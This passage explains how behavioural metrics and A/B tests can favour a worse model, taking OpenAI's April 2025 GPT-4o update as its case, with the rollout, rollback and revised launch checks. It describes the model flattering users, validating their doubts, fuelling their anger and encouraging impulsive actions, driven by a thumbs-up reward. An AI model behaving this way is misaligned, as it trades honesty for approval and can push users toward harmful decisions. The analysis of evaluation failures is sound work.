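Behavioural metrics can also favour a version that is worse for users, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

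OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch of a new model. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model in a small A/B test that measured thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and began the rollout on April 24. On April 27 it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the old version. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

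Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI made a statistical error. Users probably did prefer the new model, on average, in the short run, and a t-test on their ratings would have correctly shown this. But the ratings measured whether people liked an answer, and people often like being agreed with. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and down, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test used the same kind of feedback, so it was not an independent check on that part of the training.

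In this case, a model-based judge that graded replies for sycophancy might have detected the change before launch, even though users' ratings did not. OpenAI decided to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and an optional early testing phase for some releases. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including problems identified from testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good.
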